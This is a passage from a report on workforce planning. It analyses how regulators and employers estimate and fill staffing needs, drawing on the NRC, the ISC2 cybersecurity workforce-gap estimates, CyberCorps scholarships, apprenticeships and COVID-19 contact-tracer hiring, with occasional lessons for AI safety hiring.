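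Replacing these people will take years. At Hanford, some project directors need up to ten years to qualify for overseeing certain large projects, and colleagues may still consider someone a new hire after two to five years (Barber 2026, *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds*, quoting the GAO report). The office planned to hire about 174 people in 2026, but a beginner hired then might not qualify to oversee one of those projects until 2036.

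The clean-up office knows the waste will still be there in ten years, so it can plan training that far ahead if it has the money, whereas the NRC has to guess how many reactors companies will want to build.

### Hiring before demand is certain

A regulator that waits for applications before hiring will be short of trained reviewers when the work is heaviest, but hiring early may leave it with too many. It can use simple arithmetic to work out when hiring early makes sense.

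Let *p* be the probability that the regulator will need one more reviewer. Let *O* be the cost of employing a reviewer who turns out to be unnecessary, and *U* the cost of lacking one who turns out to be necessary. Hiring early risks an expected cost of *(1 − p)O*, while waiting risks *pU*. Hiring early is therefore better when:

*p > O / (O + U)*

If a missing reviewer costs three times as much as an unnecessary one, the regulator should hire whenever the chance of needing that person is above 25%. A regulator that followed this rule would often hire people it turned out not to need. So the NRC was not necessarily wrong to expand in 2006, even though companies finished only two reactors.

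Fees from the companies that the NRC regulates cover about 85% of its budget, so owners of existing reactors can see the cost of idle reviewers in their bills. Having too few staff mainly hurts applicants, who wait longer, and the public, if an overworked inspector misses something. This probably gives the companies that pay most of the fees a reason to prefer a smaller agency than the public would.

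A regulator can reduce *O* by hiring people who will be useful even if the forecast is wrong. In 2006 NRC managers concluded that most of the skills used to regulate existing reactors also applied to reviewing new ones, so some staff could move between the two. The agency also planned to give about a third of its 2008 review work to contractors, whom it could stop using when the work ran out.

Normal attrition makes it easier to correct a surplus than a shortage. An agency of 4,000 people that loses 6% of its staff a year can shrink by 240 in a year without dismissing anyone. But if it hires very few people for several years, it will have few mid-career staff to take over when older staff retire.

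Companies that audit AI systems may soon face the same choice. If they wait for Massachusetts to pass its bill on independent risk assessments, they may not have time to train enough auditors. If they hire now and the bill fails, they may not have enough clients to pay the new auditors. They could reduce the risk by hiring people who can also do voluntary testing for AI companies, or by asking a funder to guarantee the first year or two of salaries.

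## The cybersecurity workforce gap: how the numbers were made

The NRC estimated how many people it needed by listing the tasks in a licence review. No single employer could draw up such a list for all of cybersecurity, so the field's best-known estimates come from surveys of its workers. In 2024 ISC2, a professional body that certifies cybersecurity workers, estimated a worldwide workforce gap of 4.8 million people, compared with a workforce of only 5.5 million. It published no figure in 2025.

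The cybersecurity workforce gap includes jobs that no employer has funded. It could therefore grow by 19% in a year when American employers were advertising fewer cybersecurity jobs and a quarter of security teams had layoffs.

### From 1.5 million to 4.8 million

The early figures were forecasts. In 2015 the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan, which ran ISC2's survey, predicted that the world would have 1.5 million too few security workers within five years, according to Help Net Security's *Key trends and opportunities in the information security profession*. Frost & Sullivan's *2017 Global Information Security Workforce Study* raised the forecast to 1.8 million by 2022, and NIST, the American standards agency, repeated that number in an information sheet.

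In 2018 ISC2 began estimating the current gap instead. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the figure was so much higher because of the new method (*Global Cybersecurity Skills Gap Reaches Three Million*). The table gives selected years, with the 2019 figures from Security Magazine's *Cybersecurity Workforce Needs to Grow 145% to Close Skills Gap*, the 2023 gap from Fortune, and the 2024 figures from ISC2 (2024).

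| Study | Worldwide gap | Estimated workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.5 million by 2020 (forecast) | – |
| 2017 | 1.8 million by 2022 (forecast) | – |
| 2018 | 2.93 million | – |
| 2019 | 4.07 million | 2.8 million |
| 2023 | about 4 million | 5.5 million |
| 2024 | 4.8 million | 5.5 million |
| 2025 | none published | – |

The gap rose by more than 1.1 million between 2018 and 2019. ISC2's *(ISC)² Cybersecurity Workforce Study, 2018* (2018) put the North American gap at 498,000, and the 2019 figure for the United States alone was 498,480. Most of the increase must therefore have come from other regions, where ISC2 generally had less information.

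ISC2's estimate of how many cybersecurity workers the United States needs has also risen as the workforce has grown. In 2019 ISC2 estimated that the country had 804,700 workers and needed about 1.3 million. By 2023 it had 1.34 million, slightly more than the earlier target, yet ISC2 still put the gap at about 480,000. Attackers had become more capable, so the need may have grown that much. Even so, a plan to close the 2019 gap by training 500,000 people could have met its goal and left the estimated gap almost unchanged.

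### How ISC2 calculated the gap

ISC2 describes its 2024 method in an appendix. It had four main steps:

1. **Survey people in the field.** ISC2 questioned 15,852 practitioners and managers. It used their answers to estimate how many security workers organizations of different sizes had and how many they would like to have over the next year.
2. **Estimate the American total.** It combined the survey results with government counts of businesses in each size band. It also used outside estimates, such as the government's count of cybersecurity analysts, and projections from its own earlier figures.
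3. **Extend the estimate to other countries.** It used similar methods abroad, but most countries had no reliable outside estimate, so it substituted figures derived from the American ones.
4. **Subtract supply from demand.** Demand is the number of extra workers that organizations want. Supply is the number of people who will enter the field in the next year, minus the number who will leave.

In full:

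*gap = (workers wanted − current workers) − (people entering − people leaving)*

Small errors in the survey can become very large ones in the total. In a country with a million small companies, overstating each one's demand by a tenth of a worker adds 100,000 people to the gap. The definition of a cybersecurity worker is also broad. Everyone surveyed for the 2021 edition, ISC2's *(ISC)² Cybersecurity Workforce Study Sheds New Light on Global Talent Demand*, spent at least a quarter of their time on security, so a small company's only IT technician could qualify.

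ISC2 left China and India out of its workforce estimate because it lacked reliable sources, but included them in its estimate of the gap. The gap formula requires the number of current workers, so it is unclear how ISC2 could estimate the gap there. The two countries may account for much of the total, since Asia-Pacific made up 73% of the gap in 2018.

ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) gave a "total workforce needed" of 10.2 million, roughly the sum of the workforce and the gap. The gap includes China and India, but the workforce estimate does not, so the total does not describe the needs of any actual group of countries and overstates the share of needed workers who are missing.

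### When "needed" means "funded"

Suppose a country has 1,000 similar companies. Each employs ten security workers, has the budget for eleven and would like sixteen. Over the next year, 1,500 people will enter the field and 1,000 will leave it. By ISC2's formula, the gap is:

*(16,000 − 10,000) − (1,500 − 1,000) = 5,500*

If "wanted" means only the posts that companies can pay for, it is:

*(11,000 − 10,000) − (1,500 − 1,000) = 500*

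Now suppose that every company cuts its budget to nine workers and dismisses one person. The security managers still want sixteen each, so the dismissals raise ISC2's gap to 6,500. But the country now has 500 more people entering the field than it has funded openings, and 1,000 dismissed workers are also looking for jobs.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2024. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that 37% of respondents to ISC2's survey had seen budget cuts and nearly 40% had seen hiring freezes. Lack of money replaced lack of talent as the most common explanation for shortages. According to Assured (2024), security specialist Ira Winkler accused ISC2 of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" while people who had lost their jobs were searching for work for six months to more than a year.

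ISC2 (2018) explained that its workforce gap of 2.93 million was not a count of open job postings, but Verdict reported it as the number of unfilled jobs. Veltsos (2019), writing on an IBM blog, described the next year's figure the same way. In September 2025, Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, listed four global totals between 2.8 million and 4.8 million and concluded that nobody knew the right one.

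An AI safety survey could easily avoid this confusion by asking employers separately how many jobs they can fund and how many people they would like to have. Neev Parikh's wish for a field ten times larger is an answer only to the second question.

### The gap as a measure of risk

A good defence of ISC2's figure is that, unlike a count of vacancies, it can include worthwhile work that employers will not pay for, like that of the chemical plant's safety inspector. When criminals steal a hospital's records, the patients suffer too, so the hospital may hire fewer security workers than the patients would want.

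People in the field report that understaffing is dangerous. In ISC2 (2024), 58% of respondents said skills gaps put their organization at significant risk. In ISC2 (2025), 72% agreed that cutting security staff significantly increases the risk of a breach. About a quarter said missing skills had led to oversights in procedures, and a similar share reported badly configured systems.

The amount of work can also grow while hiring falls. In October 2026, when American job postings were at a four-year low, Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record of more than 1,400 flaws.

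But headcount is a poor measure of risk. The first security worker at a hospital probably prevents far more harm than the twentieth, yet the lack of either adds one to the gap. The estimates also come from security staff, who know the dangers well but do not have to decide what their employer should give up to pay for another colleague. A better test would compare how many breaches were later suffered by organizations that reported a staff shortage and by similar ones that said they had enough staff. ISC2's surveys record opinions and past problems, so they cannot show how much safer anyone would be if the gap were halved.

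A rising gap is reasonable evidence that security staff feel their employers are more exposed. But it doesn't show whether there will be a job for a student or how many people a government should train.

### Why ISC2 stopped publishing it

ISC2 said it dropped the workforce gap estimate from its 2025 study because respondents in 2024 and 2025 considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing people. That justifies measuring skills, but ISC2 could have done so and kept estimating the gap. Respondents still reported staff shortages, although the share who thought they had the right number of staff had risen from 30% to 34%. A third said their organizations could not afford enough people.

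No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 study came out on 4 December, so the next one may be late.

ISC2 has a commercial interest in how people see the job market, because it sells certifications. ISC2 (2025) reported more than 265,000 certified members and associates. It also sponsored Help Net Security's *30 years of change. One credential still leads* (2026), an article promoting its best-known certificate, the CISSP. ISC2's 2021 release reported that certified workers earned $33,000 more than uncertified workers, but certified workers may be more experienced, so the difference does not show what a certificate is worth.

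ISC2 stands to benefit whether it reports a shortage of people, which encourages newcomers to buy a first certificate, or a shortage of skills, which encourages existing workers to buy another. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of organizations think their teams lack the right skills, and SANS, which sells training, also stands to benefit from that message.

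None of this shows that ISC2 inflated its numbers. It reported layoffs and falling recruitment along with the gap, which a purely promotional study might have left out. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the calculation, because ISC2's *(ISC)2 Cybersecurity Workforce Study, 2022* (2022) calls the method behind its workforce estimate "proprietary".

### Job postings and government counts

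CyberSeek, a website run by NIST with the trade association CompTIA and the data company Lightcast, counts American job postings over twelve months. It counted 313,000 in the year to September 2018, 504,300 a year later, and about 570,000 in the year to August 2023. The total then fell to 457,000, according to GIXtools' *Global cybersecurity talent gap widens*.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, commissioned a review of such figures. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) describes CyberSeek's 570,000 and ISC2's US gap of 480,000 as similar estimates of unfilled jobs. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because CyberSeek's figure includes every job advertised during the year, even those filled within two weeks, while ISC2's includes jobs that nobody had advertised.

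NCSES researchers searched commercial job sites in 2024 and found between 14,000 and 55,000 live postings, depending on the site and the search terms. The higher number is compatible with CyberSeek's. If employers post 570,000 jobs evenly over a year and each posting stays up for five weeks, about 55,000 are live at any time. That number is roughly a ninth of ISC2's gap. It may be too low, because some employers do not advertise and a wider search, for jobs requiring data security skills, found more than 100,000 postings.

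NCSES also tried to count the workers, using a narrow and a broad definition. The narrow definition includes only information security analysts and degrees in computer security. The broad definition adds eight other computing occupations, such as database administrators, and 25 related types of degree.

| United States | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, 2022 | 164,000 | 3,492,000 |
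| Unemployed, 2022 | 2,500 | 74,000 |
| Degrees and certificates awarded, 2022 | 25,000 | 259,000 |

The broad estimate of the workforce is 21 times the narrow one. Adding 480,000 people would nearly quadruple the workforce under the narrow definition and increase it by 14% under the broad one. The true number is somewhere in between, since most database administrators spend only part of their time on security. NCSES suggested that the country might not lack new workers, and that unclear routes into the profession might explain the difficulty in hiring.

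The evidence on pay is thinner. Information security analysts earned a median of $112,000 in 2022, but one year's figure cannot show whether pay was rising. The average salary in ISC2's survey rose from $83,000 in 2020 to $90,900 in 2021, although the respondents had changed. In the 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the past year and 57% had received a raise of less than 10%, which looks less like employers outbidding one another.

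The most recent count comes from CyberSN, a staffing company. It takes American postings from the data provider JobSpikr, which removes duplicates, and sorts them by the work they describe instead of by job title. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) gives these totals:

| January to September | Postings | 2026 compared with that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | −14% |
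| 2024 | 244,911 | −4% |
| 2025 | 320,210 | −26% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | – |

*The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) notes that 2025 was unusually strong, so the 26% fall overstates the decline. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that postings in the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, which CyberSN's researchers took as a sign that demand had settled at a lower level. They could not tell whether employers needed fewer people or 2025 had been an exception.

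Job postings were a better guide for job seekers than ISC2's global gap, although they do not show how many people employers hired. Both CyberSN and CyberSeek recorded fewer postings in 2024 than in 2023, while ISC2's gap grew.

### RAND's forecast

*Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014) is a study of the cybersecurity workforce from RAND, where Arrow and Capron had worked on the shortage of engineers in the 1950s. It reviews earlier reports and draws on interviews with an outside expert and representatives of 13 organizations: five government bodies, five educational institutions, two security companies and a defence firm. It uses labour economics to predict what would happen next.

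They dated the sudden rise in demand to 2007, after cyberattacks on Estonia and reports of Chinese intrusions into Pentagon computers. Training takes years, so offering higher pay could not immediately bring in many more workers, and for a time employers mostly bid up salaries. Recruiting and training skilled staff is also expensive, which made some employers slow to expand. Eventually, higher pay would attract students and workers from related fields, the workforce would grow, and pay would fall, though not to its 2007 level.

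Signs of this had already appeared. The average North American computer science department grew from 200 students in 2007 to 300 in 2012. Large organizations were filling many posts by training their own staff. Their main difficulty was with the top 1 to 5% of specialists, who could find well-hidden intruders or unknown software flaws and could often earn more than $200,000.

RAND concluded that the difficulty in finding qualified people was "likely to solve itself". A big new training effort would take five to ten years to have much effect, and demand might have fallen by then. RAND compared this to choosing engineering because of Sputnik and finishing a master's degree shortly before the layoffs of the early 1970s.

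It also proposed reducing the need for specialists, which none of the earlier reports had recommended. Organizations could stop using programs with frequent security flaws, such as Java and Adobe's Flash, and adopt more closed systems like the iPhone's. They could move their data to cloud services, where one provider's experts would protect many customers. A more radical option was an office computer with its main programs built permanently into the hardware, so that restarting it would remove any malicious software.

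However, better technology would not necessarily reduce hiring. An employer that wants to keep risk below a fixed level needs fewer specialists if each has better tools. But an employer that hires as long as the next specialist prevents more damage than they cost may hire more, because better tools let each one prevent more. The same could be true of AI safety researchers with good AI assistants.

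RAND was right that supply would respond. The number of degrees and certificates in computer security rose 271% between 2012 and 2022. The reasons people gave for shortages changed too. In the 2015 survey, 62% of respondents said their organizations had too few security workers even though they had the budget for more. By 2024, the most common explanation was a lack of budget. Qualified people may have become easier to find, but budget cuts probably account for some of the change.

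But the adjustment took much longer than the study's tone suggested, because demand kept growing. CyberSeek's count of postings rose by about 80% in the five years to August 2023. RAND had warned that its advice to let the market adjust might prove wrong if demand kept growing. Companies still needed specialists after moving to the cloud. In 2025, cloud security was the second most common skill that teams said they lacked, after AI. The need might have been even greater if companies had kept all their data on their own machines.

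RAND's warning about training too many people would have been poor advice for a student who began a four-year degree in 2014 and graduated in 2018, when job postings were rising quickly. It would have been useful to someone who began in 2022 and graduated in 2026, when postings were at a four-year low.

Most cybersecurity workers have not had to take that risk, because they moved into the field from other IT jobs. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 56% had done so, while only 10% had entered through a cybersecurity education. An experienced network engineer can learn security after demand appears and has another occupation to return to if demand falls.

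## Why cybersecurity beginners could not find jobs despite the reported gap

Many people who trained for cybersecurity without first working in IT could not find a cybersecurity job, even while ISC2 was reporting a worldwide gap of millions of workers. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* reports that 9% of cybersecurity graduates were unemployed about 15 months after finishing their courses, compared with 5% of all graduates. Only 31% of the cybersecurity graduates who had jobs were cybersecurity professionals.

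Beginners can fail to find work despite the reported gap because the gap includes jobs that nobody has funded, and most of the funded jobs are for people with experience. It is less obvious why employers who complained of a shortage did not train more beginners.

### What the advertisements asked for

The UK study found 32,370 advertisements for core cybersecurity jobs in 2024, a third fewer than in 2023. Most (63%) were for people with two to six years' experience. The share open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and 17% in 2024.

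Together, these figures imply that advertisements open to beginners roughly halved in a year, from about 10,600 to 5,500. About 8,500 graduates and retrained workers were entering the field each year, not counting apprentices, who already have employers. The comparison is rough because some employers recruit without advertising and one advertisement can lead to several hires, but beginners were clearly competing for fewer openings.

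Even jobs described as entry-level often require experience. Access Cyber's *We Reviewed 10,584 Cybersecurity Job Postings* found that 71% of advertisements labelled "junior" or "entry-level" asked for one to three years of experience, though only 8% specified paid professional experience. Cyberbit reported in 2026 that 75% of junior jobs required hands-on experience. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the first comes from an undated blog post and Cyberbit sells practical security training.

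In December 2024, a separate and more informative ISC2 survey of 929 hiring managers in six countries found that 34% required entry-level recruits to hold ISC2's own CISSP certificate, and 38% required a similar one called CISA (ISC2, 2025). Both normally require at least five years of professional experience.

In the foreword, Dan Houser, who chaired ISC2's board in 2024 and had just lost a consulting job, wrote that recruiters often received more than 1,000 applications on the first day of a posting. Many came from automated tools and had been polished by AI. One person can now apply for hundreds of jobs, so there are far fewer serious candidates than applications. Still, the volume of applications helps explain why a capable beginner might never get an interview.

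### Which explanations fit

Unrealistic advertisements were probably not the main obstacle, because they would have kept entry-level posts open for a long time. In ISC2's survey, 61% of hiring managers said they usually filled these posts within three months. Either they were ignoring their own requirements or they were finding experienced people willing to take junior jobs. Removing the CISSP requirement from advertisements would encourage the right people to apply but would not increase the number of jobs.

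A better explanation is that security work builds on other computing jobs. Someone who has never run a network will struggle to tell whether unusual traffic comes from an attack or a badly configured printer. For many people, the first step into cybersecurity may therefore be a job on an IT help desk. In British companies that sell security products and services, 52% of the workforce came from another security job, 28% from a job outside security and only 15% straight from education or an apprenticeship. In ISC2's survey, 90% of managers said they would consider a candidate whose only qualification was IT experience.

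That explains why beginners have long found it hard to enter the field, but not why the share of British job advertisements open to them fell by a third between 2022 and 2024, because the work did not change that much in those two years.

Weak demand fits the timing better. As job advertisements became scarcer, fewer British security companies reported hard-to-fill posts. The UK government also found that security jobs paid 33% more than other IT jobs in 2022 but about 12% more in 2024, although a change in how the data provider collected salaries may explain some of the drop. Employers have little reason to hire a beginner when experienced people are looking for work.

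The hiring managers ISC2 surveyed were more optimistic about money, and 73% said they had the budget to staff their teams adequately. But the survey included only managers who already had entry-level or junior staff, so it left out employers that had stopped hiring beginners or had never started.

Many businesses also need basic security work but don't have enough of it to fill a job. About 699,000 British businesses, or 49%, lacked the skills for at least one basic task, such as setting up a firewall. A beginner could learn to do much of this work, but a restaurant with six employees would not hire someone for it.

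### What it costs to train a beginner

In ISC2's survey, 81% of managers said an entry-level recruit could learn to work independently within a year, most commonly in four to nine months. About three-quarters put the cost of training below $5,000, and 31% put it below $1,000.

Those amounts probably cover little more than courses and exams. Suppose a recruit earns $80,000 a year and does half the work of a qualified colleague for the first six months. The employer pays $20,000 for work it does not get. If a senior colleague on $150,000 spends a fifth of those six months supervising, that costs another $15,000. With a $5,000 course, the total is $40,000.

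The senior colleague's time may be harder to find than the money. Half of the organizations in ISC2's survey offered no mentoring. Many managers said they had other ways to train people, but 36% said they lacked staff who could or would mentor, and 32% said their teams were too busy. British employers said remote work made supervision harder. One large, fully remote company said it could not take juniors because they needed to sit beside someone and watch. A shortage of experienced staff can therefore reduce the number of jobs for beginners.

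The employer also risks losing the recruit to a competitor. Suppose that after training she is worth $100,000 a year to any employer, and her current employer still pays her $80,000. It gains $20,000 a year and recovers the $40,000 cost of training her in two years. But a rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her $95,000. If her employer matches the offer, it gains only $5,000 a year and needs eight years to recover the cost. Each employer would rather hire someone trained elsewhere, so together they train too few people.

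This incentive is probably real, but it is hard to say how much it matters. In ISC2's survey, 58% of managers worried about junior staff leaving, yet 91% offered training during working hours. Some British employers did give this worry as a reason not to invest in training. Annual turnover at British security companies was 12%, and at that rate 77% of recruits would remain after two years. Newly trained people may leave faster, since they have the most to gain from moving.

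An employer can reduce the risk by paying less during training, as in an apprenticeship, or by getting the trainee to agree to stay. Otherwise somebody else has to share the cost. The owner of one very small British security business asked for tax breaks for companies that train people.

### Senior titles and AI

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) compares job advertisements in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026 with those from the same months a year earlier. Advertisements with senior titles rose by 65%, those with junior titles by 5.9%, and all cybersecurity advertisements by 9.5%.

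Employers wanted many more senior people, but these figures don't show that they turned away from juniors in particular. Senior titles made up only 6.7% of advertisements and junior titles 0.7%. To match the overall growth, advertisements with neither kind of title must have grown by about 6%, almost exactly as fast as the junior ones. Even the overall growth is uncertain, since CyberSN found far fewer American postings in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier.

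Cisco argues that AI is automating the work beginners used to learn from. A first-tier analyst in a security operations centre sorts alerts, looks up related information and follows standard procedures, and AI can now do much of this. Employers also expect more of beginners. The share of advertisements requiring AI skills doubled to 28.5%, and in a survey of 8,000 security leaders, 49% said experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates.

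All this makes it plausible that AI is reducing the number of jobs for beginners, but the study doesn't test it, for example by comparing hiring at employers that automated this work with hiring at similar ones that did not. Operations-centre analyst was still the third most advertised role, with 12% of postings. AI is also an unlikely explanation for the earlier fall in Britain, because Cisco says agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves arrived in 2025. The study comes from a consortium that Cisco founded with Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies, according to Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*. Several of these companies sell AI tools or training.

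Cisco recommends that junior staff still do some basic tasks by hand, much as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. That seems sensible, but an employer would pay for slower work to train someone who might leave.

### CyberCorps: a scholarship in return for service

Since 2001 the American government has paid for students to train for public-sector cybersecurity jobs. The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service covers tuition and a stipend for up to three years. Graduates must then work in an approved job for as long as they held the scholarship, starting within 18 months of graduation. The programme aims to place at least 70% of them in federal executive agencies. Those who do not complete their service must repay the scholarship, which becomes a loan if they can't.

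The obligation makes it much harder for another employer to hire a graduate away. Agencies can also hire CyberCorps graduates without the usual competitive hiring process, and they can try students out first as interns. Security clearances, which long delayed the FBI's linguists, can go through during the internship.

The CyberCorps scholarship programme began with a class of 31 students. By October 2025 it had enrolled 6,146 people, of whom 5,341 had graduated, according to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). It placed 81% of the graduates who had enrolled in 2001, 85% of those from 2002, 92% of those from 2003, and between 93% and 100% of those from each class that enrolled between 2004 and 2018. The yearly figures for more recent classes are unreliable. The placements for all years add up to 4,056, but the published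 total is 4,724.

The programme's overall placement rate of 95.3% leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for work. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%, though some will presumably find jobs before their deadline. Between 2015 and October 2025, more than 80% of the graduates who found qualifying jobs did so within six months. The National Security Agency has hired 846 graduates, more than any other employer.

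The scholars' supervisors seem pleased, and 72% rated them above other employees in similar jobs. But universities choose the scholars competitively, so, as with the Epidemic Intelligence Service, they may be people who would have done well anyway. In a survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, about half had stayed in their first post for more than three years. This doesn't show how many stayed in government, because some who left may have moved to another agency.

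CyberCorps is also too small to have closed a national workforce gap. It has placed about 200 people a year, and its 2025 budget was $72 million. But it reliably brought beginners into government as long as agencies were hiring.

### When the government stopped hiring

In February 2025, federal agencies including NASA and the health department began withdrawing job offers to CyberCorps students as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Work for a government contractor did not count towards the scholarship's service obligation. A student at Indiana University who already owed more than $100,000 would owe another $150,000 if the scholarship became a loan.

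About 250 scholars began organizing to seek relief. The programme's administrators advised students to "get creative" in their job search and cancelled the January 2026 job fair, where agencies normally recruited. Some of the programme's virtual fairs did take place, but participants told CyberScoop (*Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*) that some of the agencies had no jobs to offer. The administration also proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65%.

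In the summer of 2025, 27 universities partly made up for the missing internships by giving 76 scholars paid research projects on campus. The programme stopped enrolling new students that autumn and resumed in January 2026 under a new name, with AI added to its remit.

The hiring problems continued in 2026. In February, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to run CyberCorps, told students it would have 100 internships once Congress funded its parent department. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reported that the agency had cancelled them all by spring. The government's personnel office was planning to give unplaced graduates more time, and said it was confident of placing nearly all of them within a couple of months. The extension would delay their debt, but they would still need to find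 an agency that was hiring.

CyberCorps required students to work for the government after graduating but did not guarantee them jobs, so the students bore a risk that the government controlled. Physicists who graduated into the surplus of 1970, by contrast, did not have to repay their fellowships. Some participants proposed cancelling the repayment when a graduate has looked properly and there is no job. The government could also stop the 18-month clock during a hiring freeze, or let graduates complete their service with contractors. Any AI safety funder that offers scholarships on similar terms should decide in advance what happens if the jobs disappear.

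### Apprenticeships in England and Washington

Apprentices have a job before they start training. In England, they can earn a degree in cybersecurity while working, without paying tuition fees. If their employer later cuts jobs, they may be out of work, but they do not owe the government for their education.

British employers interviewed by researchers were more positive about apprentices than about graduates, who they often felt lacked practical experience. This is weak evidence that apprenticeships teach more, because employers choose their own apprentices. A fair test would compare apprentices with graduates who were equally promising at 18.

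Only about 600 apprentices a year enter the British cybersecurity workforce, compared with about 6,000 graduates. The number starting apprenticeships in England rose by 18% in the 2022/23 academic year but by only 2% in the next, when employers were also advertising fewer jobs. Apprenticeships depend on employers hiring, so they are likely to stall in a weak job market. That keeps people from training for jobs they can't get, but it also means that few start training just before demand recovers.

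A newer American apprenticeship at the University of the District of Columbia lasts twelve months, with 15 weeks of intensive teaching followed by nine months working on teams at Accenture, a consulting firm. Nearly half of the managers in ISC2's survey used apprenticeships to find junior recruits.

Oregon State University gives students experience before they have an employer. Its security operations centre follows the model of a teaching hospital, as the Epidemic Intelligence Service did. Students spend a year working under experienced professionals to protect schools, local governments and nonprofits in areas with few other services. They gain experience by doing basic work that small organizations need and cannot hire anyone to do, but the university still has to find the professionals to supervise them.

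### Who teaches the beginners

Universities compete with private employers for people who could teach security. CyberCorps allows up to 10% of its graduates to fulfil their obligation by teaching at a participating university, but the National Science Foundation lists only 16 of 4,724 graduates as placed in university faculty jobs. Most graduates had no doctorate, which many academic posts require. Those who earned one between 2020 and 2025 had an average starting salary of about $115,000.

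Retraining existing teachers is quicker. The foundation funds a centre at Whatcom Community College in Washington State that has offered professional development to 2,381 faculty members.

British universities expanded their cybersecurity teaching despite any shortage of teachers. The number of courses rose by 22% in one year, to 709, and the number of people completing postgraduate degrees in the subject rose by 50%. A shortage of teachers may still have affected what students learned, since employers complained that graduates had only a general knowledge of security. More teachers could make the courses more practical. But if universities used the extra teachers mainly to enrol more students, even more graduates would compete for the same few thousand entry-level jobs.

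## Emergency hiring in public health and drug regulation during COVID-19

In 2020 health departments hired thousands of beginners, which few cybersecurity employers would do. American states had about 11,000 contact tracers in the spring and more than 70,000 by December. England signed contracts for 21,000 tracers within weeks but then had almost no work for most of them. Drug regulators could not use beginners, so they moved experienced reviewers away from other work.

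### How many tracers the United States needed

A contact tracer calls someone who has tested positive, asks who they have been close to, and then calls those people to ask them to stay at home. With COVID-19, contacts had to do so for 14 days, and a tracer might call again to ask about symptoms or help them get food. Health departments had long traced contacts for tuberculosis and syphilis, for which they usually have weeks to find someone. People could pass on COVID-19 before they felt ill, so tracers had to reach contacts almost immediately.

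Contact tracing is an operational role that most adults can learn quickly. In *A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing*, Watson, Cicero and colleagues (2020) thought a high-school education was enough. Recruits had to learn how the disease spreads, why quarantine works, how to handle private information and how to use the local database. In May 2020, Johns Hopkins University released a free online course that took about six hours, and New York State required its tracers to pass it. The Epidemic Intelligence Service, by comparison, trains its investigators for two years.

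Supervisors were scarcer than recruits. Watson and colleagues wanted experienced disease investigators to manage the newcomers, but public health agencies had lost 50,000 jobs in the 2008 recession. In 2014 and 2015, monitoring nearly 30,000 travellers for Ebola had stretched many health departments to their limits.

Watson and colleagues estimated how many contact tracers the United States needed from the number per resident in places that were already tracing. Massachusetts planned to hire 1,000 people for 7 million residents, which implied about 50,000 nationally. Watson and colleagues doubled this to 100,000 because the virus had been spreading for weeks and tests were scarce. The doubling was a judgement, though the total matched a standard of 30 tracers per 100,000 people from the association of county and city health officials, which WITF's *We asked all 50 states about their contact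 tracing capacity* (2020) reported.

Others thought the country needed many more. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, suggested about 300,000, according to Route Fifty (2020). The George Washington University's *New Tool Will Help Public Health Officials Estimate the Need* (2020) gave 184,000.

| Basis of the estimate | Tracers per 100,000 people | Tracers for the whole United States |
|---|---|---|
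| New Zealand's tracing centre | 4 | 13,000 |
| Massachusetts's plan | 15 | 50,000 |
| Watson and colleagues' recommendation | 30 | 100,000 |
| George Washington University's tool | 56 | 184,000 |
| Wuhan's tracing teams | 81 | 265,000 |
| Frieden's estimate | about 100 | 300,000 |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, largely because the amount of work depends on the number of new cases. New Zealand had few cases, while Wuhan had a very large outbreak. Stacker's *What are contact tracers* explains that the university's tool allowed for this by starting with 15 tracers per 100,000 people and adjusting for each area's recent cases. But cases could double before a health department had finished hiring for the last estimate.

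Watson and colleagues estimated that 100,000 contact tracers would cost $3.6 billion for a year. Wages at $17 an hour account for about $3.5 billion of that, which left very little for supervisors, equipment or payroll taxes.

### From 11,000 to 70,000

NPR, the American public radio network, surveyed state and territorial health departments through 2020, and later did so with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The June figures come from WITF's *As states reopen, do they have the workforce they need* (2020), and the October figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *US contact tracing workforce surpasses 50,000*. The December figures come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and WQCS (2020).

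| Survey in 2020 | Tracers | States with enough for their current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 11,142 | – |
| June | 37,110 | 7 |
| October | 53,116 | – |
| December | 70,538 | 2, including reserve staff |

The workforce grew sixfold, but fewer states had enough tracers at the end than in June. In Washington State, investigations rose from about 300 a week in October to more than 5,000 a week after Thanksgiving, according to WHYY's *For overwhelmed and burnt out COVID-19 contact tracers, help is (hopefully) coming*. That is a seventeenfold increase within weeks, while the national workforce grew by a third. The December count is uncertain because 20 states and territories did not reply.

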